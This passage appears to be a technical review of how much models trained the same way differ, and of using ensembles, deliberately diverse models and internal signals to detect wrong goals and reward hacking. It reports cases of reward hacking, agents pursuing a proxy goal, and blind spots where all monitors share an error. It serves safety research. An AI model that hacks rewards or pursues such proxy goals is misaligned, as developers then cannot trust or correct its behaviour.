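Much of the agreement between language models comes from simple regularities in text. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed more than 1,400 saved versions of models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Three simple measures explained up to 98 percent of the variance in the models' word probabilities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how closely its meaning relates to the context. Models with different designs and training data also went through similar phases during training.

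This is good evidence for low path dependence in ordinary prediction. It also means that average predictions mostly reflect what any competent language model learns. A model's goals might affect only a small part of the remaining variance, such as differences in predictions on a text where an AI agent has to choose between finishing a task and obeying an instruction to stop.

A calculation shows how easily an average can hide such a difference. Suppose that two models give identical predictions except in one kind of situation, which accounts for one token in 100,000. There, one model gives a 90 percent chance to obeying and 10 percent to disobeying, while the other has these reversed. The divergence in that situation is

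$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76,$$

but it adds only about 0.00002 to the average. A random sample of 4,662 tokens, the number Fehlauer and colleagues used, would have about a 5 percent chance of including even one such case. A much larger sample would include more of them, but their effect on the average would be just as small.

Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs agreed best on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". For rare words, runs agreed less at the end of training than at the beginning, when every model gave all tokens similar probabilities. Average agreement can therefore rise while agreement on less common material remains poor, although rare words are not the same as rare situations.

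Some behaviours may not appear in small models. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, found that only models with 235 billion and 671 billion weights showed significant misalignment from insecure code on both seeds. A sweep of small models could not have measured how much that behaviour varies between runs.

### What a network keeps from its early training

Longer training does not always make runs with different starting weights agree. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with different scales of initial weights. With ordinary gradient descent and small steps, average test accuracy ranged from 85.0 percent for the smallest initial weights to 58.6 percent for the largest, although all these networks classified at least 99.5 percent of the training images correctly. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through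 the data left the gap essentially unchanged.

Changing the training method had a much larger effect. With Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, the gap was only 4.3 percentage points. Well-tuned ordinary gradient descent, with larger steps and weight decay, eliminated the gap. The researchers measure how far weight decay has erased the initialization by $\lambda\sum_k\eta_k$, the same quantity that determines when the two-weight model switches rules. Longer training therefore removes the influence of initialization only if the training method includes something that erases it.

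Developers commonly train language models with Adam-type optimizers and weight decay, so large models may well end up unaffected by the scale of their initial weights. The seed can still affect their behavior, however. In the original two-weight model, runs A and B gave outputs of +0.4 and −0.6 on the new case. With weight decay and $\lambda\sum_k\eta_k = 3$, these shrink to about +0.02 and −0.03, but they still have opposite signs, so one run still gets the case right and the other gets it wrong.

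Language models retain a trace of their seed after training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave random text to untrained models. One model with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same token, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, for about 10 percent of inputs. A model with another seed favoured a different token. The researchers then trained four smaller models from different initializations on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. With a statistical test, they could still match each trained model to its starting weights.

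The correlations behind this test are small, and the researchers measured them inside the models on random inputs. They are useful for tracing where a model came from, but they do not show that its initialization still affects its answers to real questions.

Training history can also leave lasting differences between networks. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained 20 pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair had the same initial weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 first and the other 5 to 9. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order. In 16 pairs, the two networks came within 0.2 percentage points of each other in accuracy, with both at 97 percent or higher, but they disagreed on about 3 percent of test images and their internal representations still differed.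 In a longer experiment with five pairs, both differences remained after 50,000 shared training steps.

These networks may not retain any record of which digits came first. Kwok and colleagues found that even a tiny change early in training can make two networks diverge, and reversing the order of the digits may just be one such change. Either way, similar accuracy did not show that the networks had become the same.

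Comparisons of language models' internals give mixed results. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measured how much attention models paid to each token in a text. Agreement averaged 0.82 between models that differed only in their pretraining seed, compared with 0.97 between a base model and its instruction-trained version. The two comparisons used texts of different lengths, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they fit the finding that a new pretraining run changes refusals more than new post-training does.

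In *Logic Before Language* (2026), by contrast, three runs with different seeds produced nearly the same pattern of similarity among a model's layers. However, those runs shared most of their starting weights, and two models can have the same pattern of similarity among their own layers while representing different things.

### Deliberate changes to training

Even if every seed in a sweep leads to the same behaviour, a small deliberate change to training could still lead to a different one. A sweep tries changes at random, while a developer or an attacker can choose a change for its effect. If one initialization in a quadrillion led to a different goal, a sweep would almost certainly miss it, yet a simple change to the early training data might produce that goal every time.

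When the two-weight model with the larger second feature has no weight decay, ordinary training and training with the altered early phase each give nearly the same output on every seed, but the two methods produce opposite decisions.

In pre-pretraining, a model trains briefly on artificial sequences before it trains on ordinary text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested this with sequences of matching brackets and models with three billion weights, comparing three seeds with the extra stage and three without it. The stage changed performance in the same direction on all three seeds for every category of task, with large gains on two benchmarks.

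Early changes are sometimes less predictable. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested models in several languages, the smallest with 154 million weights, and found unexpectedly high variation across three runs of each set-up. A deliberate change can have different effects with different seeds, so a developer has to test it over several runs.

The effect may also stay hidden until a later stage of training. Chang and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Lu and colleagues on branches of one pretraining run that differed only in their final data. The branches refused similar requests after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, but they refused different requests after identical post-training.

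## Using disagreement between models to detect a wrong goal

Variation between runs makes any one model harder to trust, but developers can also use it as a warning. If five models from one pipeline agree on familiar inputs but give different answers to a new one, training did not settle how to treat that input. Comparing the models reveals this even when nobody knows the right answer. Developers also don't have to guess in advance which wrong rule a model might have learned, as they would when writing a stress test. The method fails when every model has learned the same wrong goal, because they will then agree.

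### The odds of a disagreement

The developer trains $n$ models, together called an ensemble, gives them all the same new inputs and records where their choices differ. A person can then examine those inputs and decide what the models should have done. Choices are easy to compare when each model picks from a fixed list of labels. But two agents may take different routes to the same piece of cheese, so the developer has to compare which object each one reaches. Two chatbots may word the same refusal differently, so the developer has to compare whether each one complies.

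Suppose each run independently learns one of two goals, with probability $p$ for the wrong one, and that some input separates the goals, meaning that they lead to different choices there. All $n$ models have the wrong goal with probability $p^n$ and the right one with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that they disagree is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

| Share of runs with the wrong goal | 2 models | 5 models | 20 models |
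|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 10% | 33% |
| 10% | 18% | 41% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 18% | 41% | 88% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Swapping $p$ and $1-p$ leaves the formula unchanged. Five models are therefore just as likely to agree when 90 percent of runs have the wrong goal as when 10 percent do. Agreement suggests that one goal is much more common than the other, but it doesn't show which one.

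The 10 percent figure in the first row is less worrying than it looks. When only 2 percent of runs learn the wrong goal, five models usually agree because none of them has it. A developer checking one deployed model needs a different probability. If that model has the wrong goal, the chance that at least one of the other $n-1$ models has the right one, and so disagrees with it, is

$$1 - p^{\,n-1}.$$

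The chance that at least one of four comparison models learned the right goal is almost 100 percent when 2 percent of runs learn the wrong goal, 94 percent when half do, 34 percent when 90 percent do, and zero when all do. Comparing models is therefore better at detecting a rare accident of training than a bias that most runs share.

Comparing Agent-439 with a few of the other 511 maze agents would have exposed its rare preference for a white gem over a yellow line. But Langosco and colleagues' agents for the video game CoinRun ran past the coin on several seeds, so comparing them with one another would probably not have revealed the wrong goal.

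These odds also assume that the developer has found an input that separates the goals. If one request in 10,000 does so, a random sample needs about 30,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of including one. Ordinary mistakes also cause many disagreements. If each of five models independently gets 5 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong, they will disagree on about 23 percent of questions, or some 2,300 in every 10,000. A single disagreement about goals would be very hard to spot among so many. It helps to look for a model that differs from the others in the same way on many related inputs, since isolated mistakes rarely form such a pattern.

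### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The most thorough test of this idea used reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training. These scores define the goal that the language model is trained toward, although a reward model does not pursue a goal itself. Each score is a single number, so disagreement between reward models is easy to measure.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were to judge summaries of Reddit posts, a chatbot's helpfulness, and whether news summaries were factually consistent with their articles.

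For the first two tasks, the training data were pairs of answers in which a person had preferred one to the other. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, so training leaves the overall level of the scores on each prompt undecided. This does not matter for one model, but it would make a median or minimum across several models meaningless. The researchers therefore added a small penalty that pulled the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

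The 25 models were nearly equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the largest size, 3 billion weights, their accuracy averaged 71.4 percent on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2 percent on helpfulness (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The reward models differed much more when choosing among new answers. In best-of-$n$ selection, a language model writes $n$ answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The researchers then scored that answer with the other reward models. The table gives average scores for Reddit summaries at the largest size.

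| Summaries to choose from | Model that chose | Models from the same pretraining run | Models from other pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a model picks the highest-scoring of 64 summaries, some of the chosen summary's score comes from the model's own errors, because this method favours summaries that the model overrates. Models from the same pretraining run overrate many of the same summaries. Comparison with those models shows an excess of 0.25 points in the choosing model's score, while comparison with models from other pretraining runs shows 0.53. Comparing only fine-tuning runs would therefore miss more than half of the overrating that a second pretraining run would show. The true excess could be greater still, because all 25 models learned from the same human preferences.

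Two reward models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary out of 64 in 43 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for two from different runs. For the smallest models, with 220 million weights, the figures were 59 and 30 percent. Larger reward models agreed less about the best summary, although larger language models' predictions of ordinary text tend to be more alike.

The reward models disagreed more as the language model adapted to one of them during reinforcement learning and its answers moved away from those in the training data. Disagreement grew most when the researchers only weakly limited how far the language model could change, and it was again larger between reward models from different pretraining runs. This matches Chang and colleagues' refusal profiles, which correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run. However, Eisenstein and colleagues'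 pretraining seeds also determined which sample of the text each model saw, so some of the difference may come from the data.

### Reward hacking that averaging reduces

If reward models make different mistakes, it is harder for a language model to exploit all of them at once. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models and trained language models on the combined score. They tried the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the score of any answer on which the reward models disagree. The choice made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

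Ensembles of five reward models worked better when the models came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. For Reddit posts, the summary that a single large reward model picked out of 64 beat an ordinary summary 85.3 percent of the time, according to a still larger reward model. The figure rose to 87.3 percent with an ensemble whose models differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90.0 percent with one whose models came from different pretraining runs.

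The gap could be much wider in reinforcement learning. Training normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allows more reward hacking. The table shows results for the helpfulness task with the smallest reward models, using the mean of each ensemble. The scores come from the larger reward model, which was not used in training.

| Strength of the penalty | One reward model | Five fine-tuning runs | Five pretraining runs |
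|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, quality collapsed as the penalty weakened. Using reward models from five pretraining runs prevented most of the collapse, but the score still fell at the weakest penalty. Larger reward models were less fragile, and with them the three set-ups scored 2.32, 2.48 and 2.55 at that penalty.

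The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore repeated some comparisons with a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. The ensembles also did better under this judge, but it revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model had.

Neither averaging the reward models' scores nor penalizing disagreement could stop changes to which all the models in an ensemble gave higher scores. In the preference data for helpfulness, lists made up about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After training with an ensemble, about half of all answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post, while news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

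Ensembles of reward models tend to be uncertain near the boundary between good and bad answers and overconfident far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can push a language model toward answers unlike the training data, where the reward models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Coste and colleagues were more optimistic about ensembles in 2023, but they used computer-generated preferences and did not compare pretraining runs.

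### Errors that every model shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can measure. Let judge $j$'s error on an answer be $c + u_j$, where $c$ is the same for all judges and the $u_j$ are independent. With $J$ judges,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

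The shared error $c$ does not appear in the second formula. Suppose two panels each have five judges, and every judge has an error variance of 1.25. In panel A, 1.00 of this is shared and 0.25 is individual. In panel B, all of it is individual.

| | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Panel B | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Panel B's members disagree five times as much as panel A's, but the error variance of panel B's average score is less than a quarter of panel A's. Someone who used agreement to judge reliability would therefore choose the less reliable panel.

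Searching for high scores makes the shared error worse. If errors roughly follow a bell curve with variance $v$, the score of the highest-scoring of $K$ answers exceeds its true value by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average. For 64 answers, this limit is about 3.0 with panel A and 1.4 with panel B.

If every judge overrates long answers by two points, the scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were two points better. More careful analysis of the scores therefore can't distinguish the two cases. That requires outside evidence, such as human labels or answers that a computer can check.

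Real judges share much of their error. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four was worth only about 1.5 independent judges. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, the effective number is

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

An effective number of 1.5 judges implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the effective number above 1.8. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own mistakes look like an error shared by all four. They also cite a 2026 paper by Kohli, in which nine language-model judges had about two effective votes.

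They also tested five judges on school mathematics problems with known answers. They had a small language model write 32 answers to each problem, then used the judges' average score to select one. Averaging raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over a single judge (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8) and clearly reduced overrating. Over a third of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, but the panel selected a correct answer for only 10 percent of the problems. None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores was clearly better than a plain average.

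Other recent work uses ensembles that need less compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached ten small scoring layers to one frozen language model with two billion weights. Together the layers had only 20,480 trainable weights, yet they gave different scores to the same prompts and answers. This shows that training does not fully determine some scores, even when only the scoring layer is trained. But all ten layers receive the same information from the frozen model, so they will share any error caused by information that model lacks.

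*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained three reward models on different random resamples of the data and used their disagreement to recognize unfamiliar inputs. It found that keeping a language model close to its starting point in an early stage of training could worsen reward hacking in a later stage, which is a reason to monitor disagreement throughout training.

Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and that having people label the answers on which reward models disagreed was no better than having them label answers chosen at random. They suspected this was because their reward models all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues' later results support that explanation.

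### Training models to disagree on purpose

Ordinary runs can reveal only the rules that ordinary training finds. In the two-weight model with the larger second feature, almost all the runs in an ensemble of a thousand would follow the wrong feature. The weights (1, 0) fit the training data equally well, but to find them, something has to push the model away from the usual solution.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do this with a method called D-BAT. They train a first model in the usual way. They then train a second model to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on a set of unlabelled inputs from outside the training distribution. For two classes, the second model minimizes its ordinary loss plus a multiple of

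$$-\log\left(p_1^{(0)}p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)}p_2^{(0)}\right),$$

averaged over the unlabelled inputs. Here $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models give different answers if each picks a class at random according to its own probabilities. If both give 90 percent to the same class, the penalty is about 1.7. If they give 90 percent to opposite classes, it falls to about 0.2.

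In the two-weight example, the second model would have to output a positive number where the first outputs −0.6. The weights (1, 0) do this and give the correct output of +1. But the weights (3, −1) also fit the training data, and they output +5 on the new case, so requiring disagreement rules out the first model's answer but doesn't identify the intended rule.

DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced at about the same time, asks for independence instead of opposition. Suppose all the cows in a training set stand on grass and all the camels on sand. One classifier could recognize the animal and another the background. A third could give the opposite answer to the background classifier on every new picture, but it would still be using the background. Lee and colleagues therefore train several output layers, or heads, on one shared network. They penalize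 the mutual information between two heads' answers on unlabelled pictures:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big).$$

This is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. For example, suppose the unlabelled pictures show cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand in equal numbers. A head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background then agree on half the pictures, and the value is zero. A further term stops a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled picture.

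The developer then labels a few of the pictures the heads disagree on most and keeps the head that does best on them. One label, such as "cow" for a cow in a desert, can be enough to choose between two heads.

In one test, every water bird in the training photographs appeared over water and every land bird over land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. A plain ensemble of two models scored 34.8 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, because both models relied on the background. Using extra labels to choose the better of the two raised the score only to 36.0 percent, while DivDis scored 82.4 percent.

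D-BAT produced a similar improvement on coloured digits, where colour and shape both predicted the label during training but only shape did in the test. Accuracy rose from 12.3 percent, close to guessing, to 90.2 percent. The gain was smaller when the unlabelled images differed more from the test images. In a task that paired digits with photographs of vehicles, the better of the two D-BAT models scored 73.3 percent with unlabelled images like those in the test, but only 58.0 percent when the unlabelled photographs showed frogs, cats and other subjects.

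Pagliardini and colleagues also tested whether D-BAT ensembles are better at flagging unfamiliar images, which is more relevant here than accuracy. They trained ensembles of four image classifiers on five classes of photograph, then tested them on photographs from a different collection. Plain ensembles often gave more than 90 percent probability to one of the five classes, while D-BAT ensembles mostly gave less than 70 percent. On the familiar classes, D-BAT ensembles were 91.2 percent accurate, compared with 92 percent for plain ensembles.

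### Keeping the models realistic

Two models can also meet a demand for difference in useless ways. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, compare models by their input gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the output. If two models' gradients $\nabla f_1(x)$ and $\nabla f_2(x)$ are at right angles, a small change to the image that moves one output the most leaves the other unchanged. The researchers therefore penalize

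$$\cos^2\big(\nabla f_1(x), \nabla f_2(x)\big)$$

on every training image. A picture has thousands of pixels, however, and models can satisfy this by each relying on a few isolated ones. Such models may look independent and still give identical answers to every real photograph.

Teney and colleagues address this by restricting the models to realistic changes. They use unlabelled images to learn the main ways in which natural pictures vary, project each gradient onto those variations, and penalize the part left over:

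$$\left\|\mathrm{proj}\big(\nabla f(x)\big) - \nabla f(x)\right\|^2.$$

They tested this on collages of four small pictures. In training, any one of the four was enough to predict the label. Models trained in the ordinary way used only the handwritten digit, the easiest of the four. The table shows the accuracy of the best model found for each kind of picture, averaged over the four kinds. A model that had learned only the digit would score about 62 percent.

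| Training method | Models trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different gradients | 8 | 63.0% |
| Different gradients | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| Different gradients and realistic changes | 8 | 76.2% |
| The same, followed by fine-tuning | 8 | 84.8% |
| Training directly on the test conditions | | 85.5% |

The realism constraint therefore made eight models more useful than a thousand without it. A plain ensemble failed completely on this task.

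On tissue images from several hospitals, retraining the final layer with different seeds gave almost no variation. Adding both constraints produced a wide spread of models, and the best scored 81.6 percent on images from a new hospital instead of 68.4 percent. But the best model for one hospital was typically not the best for another, so choosing between them would still require a few labelled images from the new hospital.

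Teney and colleagues also suggest counting how many models can satisfy both constraints and still fit the training data. A high count would show, even before anyone chose a test, that training had left much of a model's behavior undetermined. They have not yet investigated this measure thoroughly.

### What the unlabelled data have to contain

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that DivDis and D-BAT each depend on a particular kind of unlabelled data. They varied the share of unlabelled inputs on which the wrong rule and the right rule give the same answer. D-BAT worked best when the rules never agreed, because contradicting the wrong rule then always gives the right answer. DivDis worked best when they agreed on half the inputs, which makes the two rules independent. As the share moved away from these values,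 accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. When the rules agreed on every unlabelled input, both methods did no better than guessing.

A developer looking for an unknown wrong goal would have difficulty choosing the right mixture, because it depends on how often that goal and the intended one lead to different choices. The developer could measure this only after identifying the wrong goal.

The methods also depend on a network's existing biases. On the same task, switching from the best combination of network and pretraining method to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and no combination was best on both datasets tested. In an experiment with D-BAT, a simple network reached 89 percent accuracy with one set of unlabelled images, and a ResNet reached 57 percent. With the same training images but a different unlabelled set, the simple network reached 55 percent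 and the ResNet 77 percent.

Adding more models did not help. On the bird photographs, D-BAT's best model scored 57.1 percent whether there were two models or five. Benoit and colleagues prove that a large and varied set of models may contain no useful model. Take two unlabelled inputs whose correct answers are both 1. Three models could answer (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). No two of them agree on more than half the inputs, yet none gets more than half right. Such sets exist for any number of inputs, and they can include more models as the number of inputs grows.

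These tests measure whether one of the models has learned the right rule, assuming that someone can identify the best model. Detecting a problem is easier, because the second model can be wrong and still help, as long as it disagrees with the first where the two goals lead to different choices. However, a method that rewards disagreement will also produce disagreements that mean very little.

### Costs, false alarms and blind spots

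When models in a plain ensemble disagree, the usual training procedure can produce both behaviours, and the share of runs showing each one estimates how often it occurs. Disagreement in a deliberately diverse ensemble shows only that a second rule fits the data, because those models were rewarded for disagreeing during training. A large network can usually fit its training labels and still give almost any answers on other inputs. With two possible answers and 100 unlabelled inputs, there are $2^{100}$ patterns of answers, and most correspond to no rule that ordinary training would ever find.

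D-BAT can also create false alarms when the unlabelled inputs look different from the training data, because the second model can learn to recognize those inputs and reverse its answer on them. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when this is easier than learning a new feature. The two models would then disagree on every unfamiliar input, even if the original training had left nothing important undecided.

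A person can sometimes tell which disagreements matter by finding out what each model relies on. In a task that paired digits with vehicles, highlighting the influential parts of a picture showed that one DivDis head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. This helped because the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues found that such highlighting is ineffective for cues the user does not already suspect.

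Repeating only the post-training also takes less compute. At the rates Chang and colleagues recorded for models with one billion weights, five post-training runs of one pretrained model would take about 900 GPU-hours, including the pretraining, compared with about 3,900 for five complete runs.

| Ensemble | Cost | Likely false alarms | Likely blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuning runs | One pretraining run and several short runs | Borderline cases and ordinary mistakes | Errors from the pretrained model, the data or the training method |
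| Separate pretraining runs | Several complete runs | Borderline cases and ordinary mistakes, probably more of them | Errors from the data or the training method |
| DivDis heads | About twice the cost of each ordinary training step | Rules that ordinary training would never learn | Goals that the unlabelled inputs do not separate |
| D-BAT models | One additional run for each model | The same, and reversed answers on anything unfamiliar | Goals that the unlabelled inputs do not separate |

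Plain ensembles also multiply the compute needed for every test, since each model has to process each input. DivDis avoids most of this extra compute because its heads share one network, but this means that no head can use information the network has discarded.

None of these methods can compensate for a structural failure, because plain and diverse training both tend to discard models that fit the labels less well. Lee and colleagues note that DivDis will not produce different heads when only one function fits the data well.

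### Tests on agents and language models

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to detecting goal misgeneralization. The researchers first repeated Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, testing an agent on 50,000 levels with relocated coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.1 percent of them, only slightly more than the 55.5 percent for a simple program that always moved right.

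They then applied a diversification method called ACE to images from 50 of the new levels, without any reward information. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and the other for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at a high-scoring picture for each function and chose the coin. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.7 percent of levels. An agent trained on the average of the two rewards, with no human choice, collected it in 65.4 percent.

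A developer who saw those two candidates would know that training had left the goal undecided, so this is a kind of detection, but the evidence for it is thin. The algorithm is proprietary, the experiment covers one game in which researchers already knew about both goals, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied across seeds. Some of the improvement may also have come from extra practice on levels with a relocated coin. The method compares candidate rewards, and nobody has shown that complete agents trained to disagree would split between the same two goals.

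A single agent's uncertainty is a weaker signal of a wrong goal than disagreement between models. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a CoinRun agent asked an expert for help whenever it was unusually unsure which action to take. This always improved its results, even when it rarely asked, but it tended to ask only after it had already made a mistake. An agent that confidently pursues the wrong goal can run past the coin without asking for help.

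Ensembles of value estimators, which predict an agent's future reward, have a similar limitation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives several estimators different initial weights and makes the agent discount rewards on which they disagree. This defends against unreliable or misleading rewards. In goal misgeneralization, however, the training reward was correct, and if all the estimators learned to associate it with the same proxy, they would not disagree.

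For language models, the evidence comes from reward models and from studies that ran several seeds for other reasons. In *hacktrace*, two of the nine working models trained with a penalty against reward hacking still hacked. At that rate, a set of five models would include both hacking and non-hacking models roughly 70 percent of the time, and running their programs on new inputs should show the difference. A wrong goal is harder to detect this way when the training data are strongly harmful. Wang and colleagues found that training on bad advice made GPT-4o misaligned on every seed, so comparing those runs would have revealed little.

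No ensemble, whether plain or deliberately diverse, has yet detected a previously unknown misgeneralized goal in a language model. A direct test on agents would take few resources. Researchers could draw random groups of five from the 100 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on yellow lines, run them on mazes with many kinds of object, and have someone who did not know the agents' preferences review only the disagreements. This test would measure how often the reviewer discovered that the agents pursued different colours, and how many irrelevant disagreements the reviewer also had to examine.

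## Predicting one model's behaviour from its internals

Identically trained models can behave differently, but a developer who deploys one model wants to know how that particular model will behave. To find out, the developer can train many models with the same pipeline and test each one on inputs where the rules it might have learned give different outputs. These tests show which rule each model follows. The developer then looks for an internal property, measurable on ordinary inputs, that distinguishes models that follow different rules, and checks the deployed model for that property.

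### Brackets that fit two rules

The most detailed trial of this idea is *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, in which small transformers label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$. Under the equal-count rule, a string of length $n$ is true if

$$o(n) = c(n).$$

The nesting rule also requires $o(j) \geq c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no bracket closes before it opens. The string "(())" satisfies both rules, while "())(" satisfies only the equal-count rule.

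Every training string satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule or neither, so a model could score perfectly by following either one. The researchers trained 270 models across three depths (one to three layers), two widths and three strengths of weight decay. They trained each combination 15 times, using five initializations and three data orders. All the models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on ordinary strings. The stress test used 1,000 strings with equal counts but faulty nesting, on which a model scores 100 percent if it follows the nesting rule and 0 if it only counts.

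Sixty-six models scored exactly 0, and 28 scored at least 90 percent. Another 18 followed a third rule, classifying a string as true if it began with an opening bracket. They scored about 55 percent, which is close to what guessing would give. This rule gets half the false training strings wrong, so these models must have used a more accurate rule on ordinary strings and relied on the first bracket only when a string was unfamiliar.

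### An attention pattern that accompanies nesting

A transformer's attention heads determine how much the calculation at one position draws on each of the others. These models give their answer at a marker at the end of the string, so the researchers examined where each head attends from that marker.

The researchers called a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point, as at the third bracket in "())(". A head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violation more attention than any non-violation, or gives every violation less. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 percent of the ordinary strings that contained both violations and non-violations.

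Of the two- and three-layer models with a hierarchical head, 96 percent scored above 50 percent on the nesting test. About a third of the models that scored that well had no such head. Some of the correct predictions were easy, because every two-layer model with the strongest weight decay learned nesting.

A harder test is to predict the rule for models that were not used to build the predictor. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, where 0.5 is chance. The attention statistics are five simple measures, such as the largest weight a head gives to any position.

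| Predictor | Models with familiar settings | Models with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the settings are familiar, knowing them is more useful than looking inside the model. But the last column is closer to a developer's problem. Each group of unseen models had the same depth and weight decay, so the models differed only in seed and in width, which had no significant effect on the rule. The settings are then almost useless for telling the models apart, but the internal signs can still be used to identify the right one in about three pairs out of four.

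### Heads that work against the rule they predict

To check whether hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier positions and tested the models again.

The result depended on the type of head. Some heads always favour violations, and removing them made models worse at nesting. Sign-matching heads were more common. They attend to violations if the string ends with too many closing brackets and to the other positions if it doesn't. Models with these heads became better at nesting when the researchers removed this pattern.

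A likely reason is that every string in the stress test ends with equal counts. A sign-matching head therefore attends to the positions where nothing is wrong rather than to the evidence of faulty nesting. Such a head still predicts the nesting rule because it shows that the network distinguishes violations from other positions, which comparing totals does not require. The researchers suggest that these heads are either a by-product of learning the nesting rule or a useful mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

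A component that reliably predicts a behaviour can therefore be the wrong one to edit. A developer who removed a model's sign-matching heads to stop it from nesting would strengthen the behaviour. The developer would be unlikely to notice this in tests on ordinary strings, because removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy there by only 0.6 percentage points on average.

### The same approach with English questions

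The study's second population is closer to a seed sweep, because its 79 models differ essentially only in seed. They are six-layer transformers that turn statements into questions, trained using Qin and colleagues' procedure. The internal sign is an attention head in the first three layers that puts over 20 percent of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary verb just before the model writes the question, in at least 80 percent of ordinary sentences.

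Fifty-nine models had such a head. The published accuracy figures imply roughly the following counts.

| | Follows the English rule | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 |
| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 |

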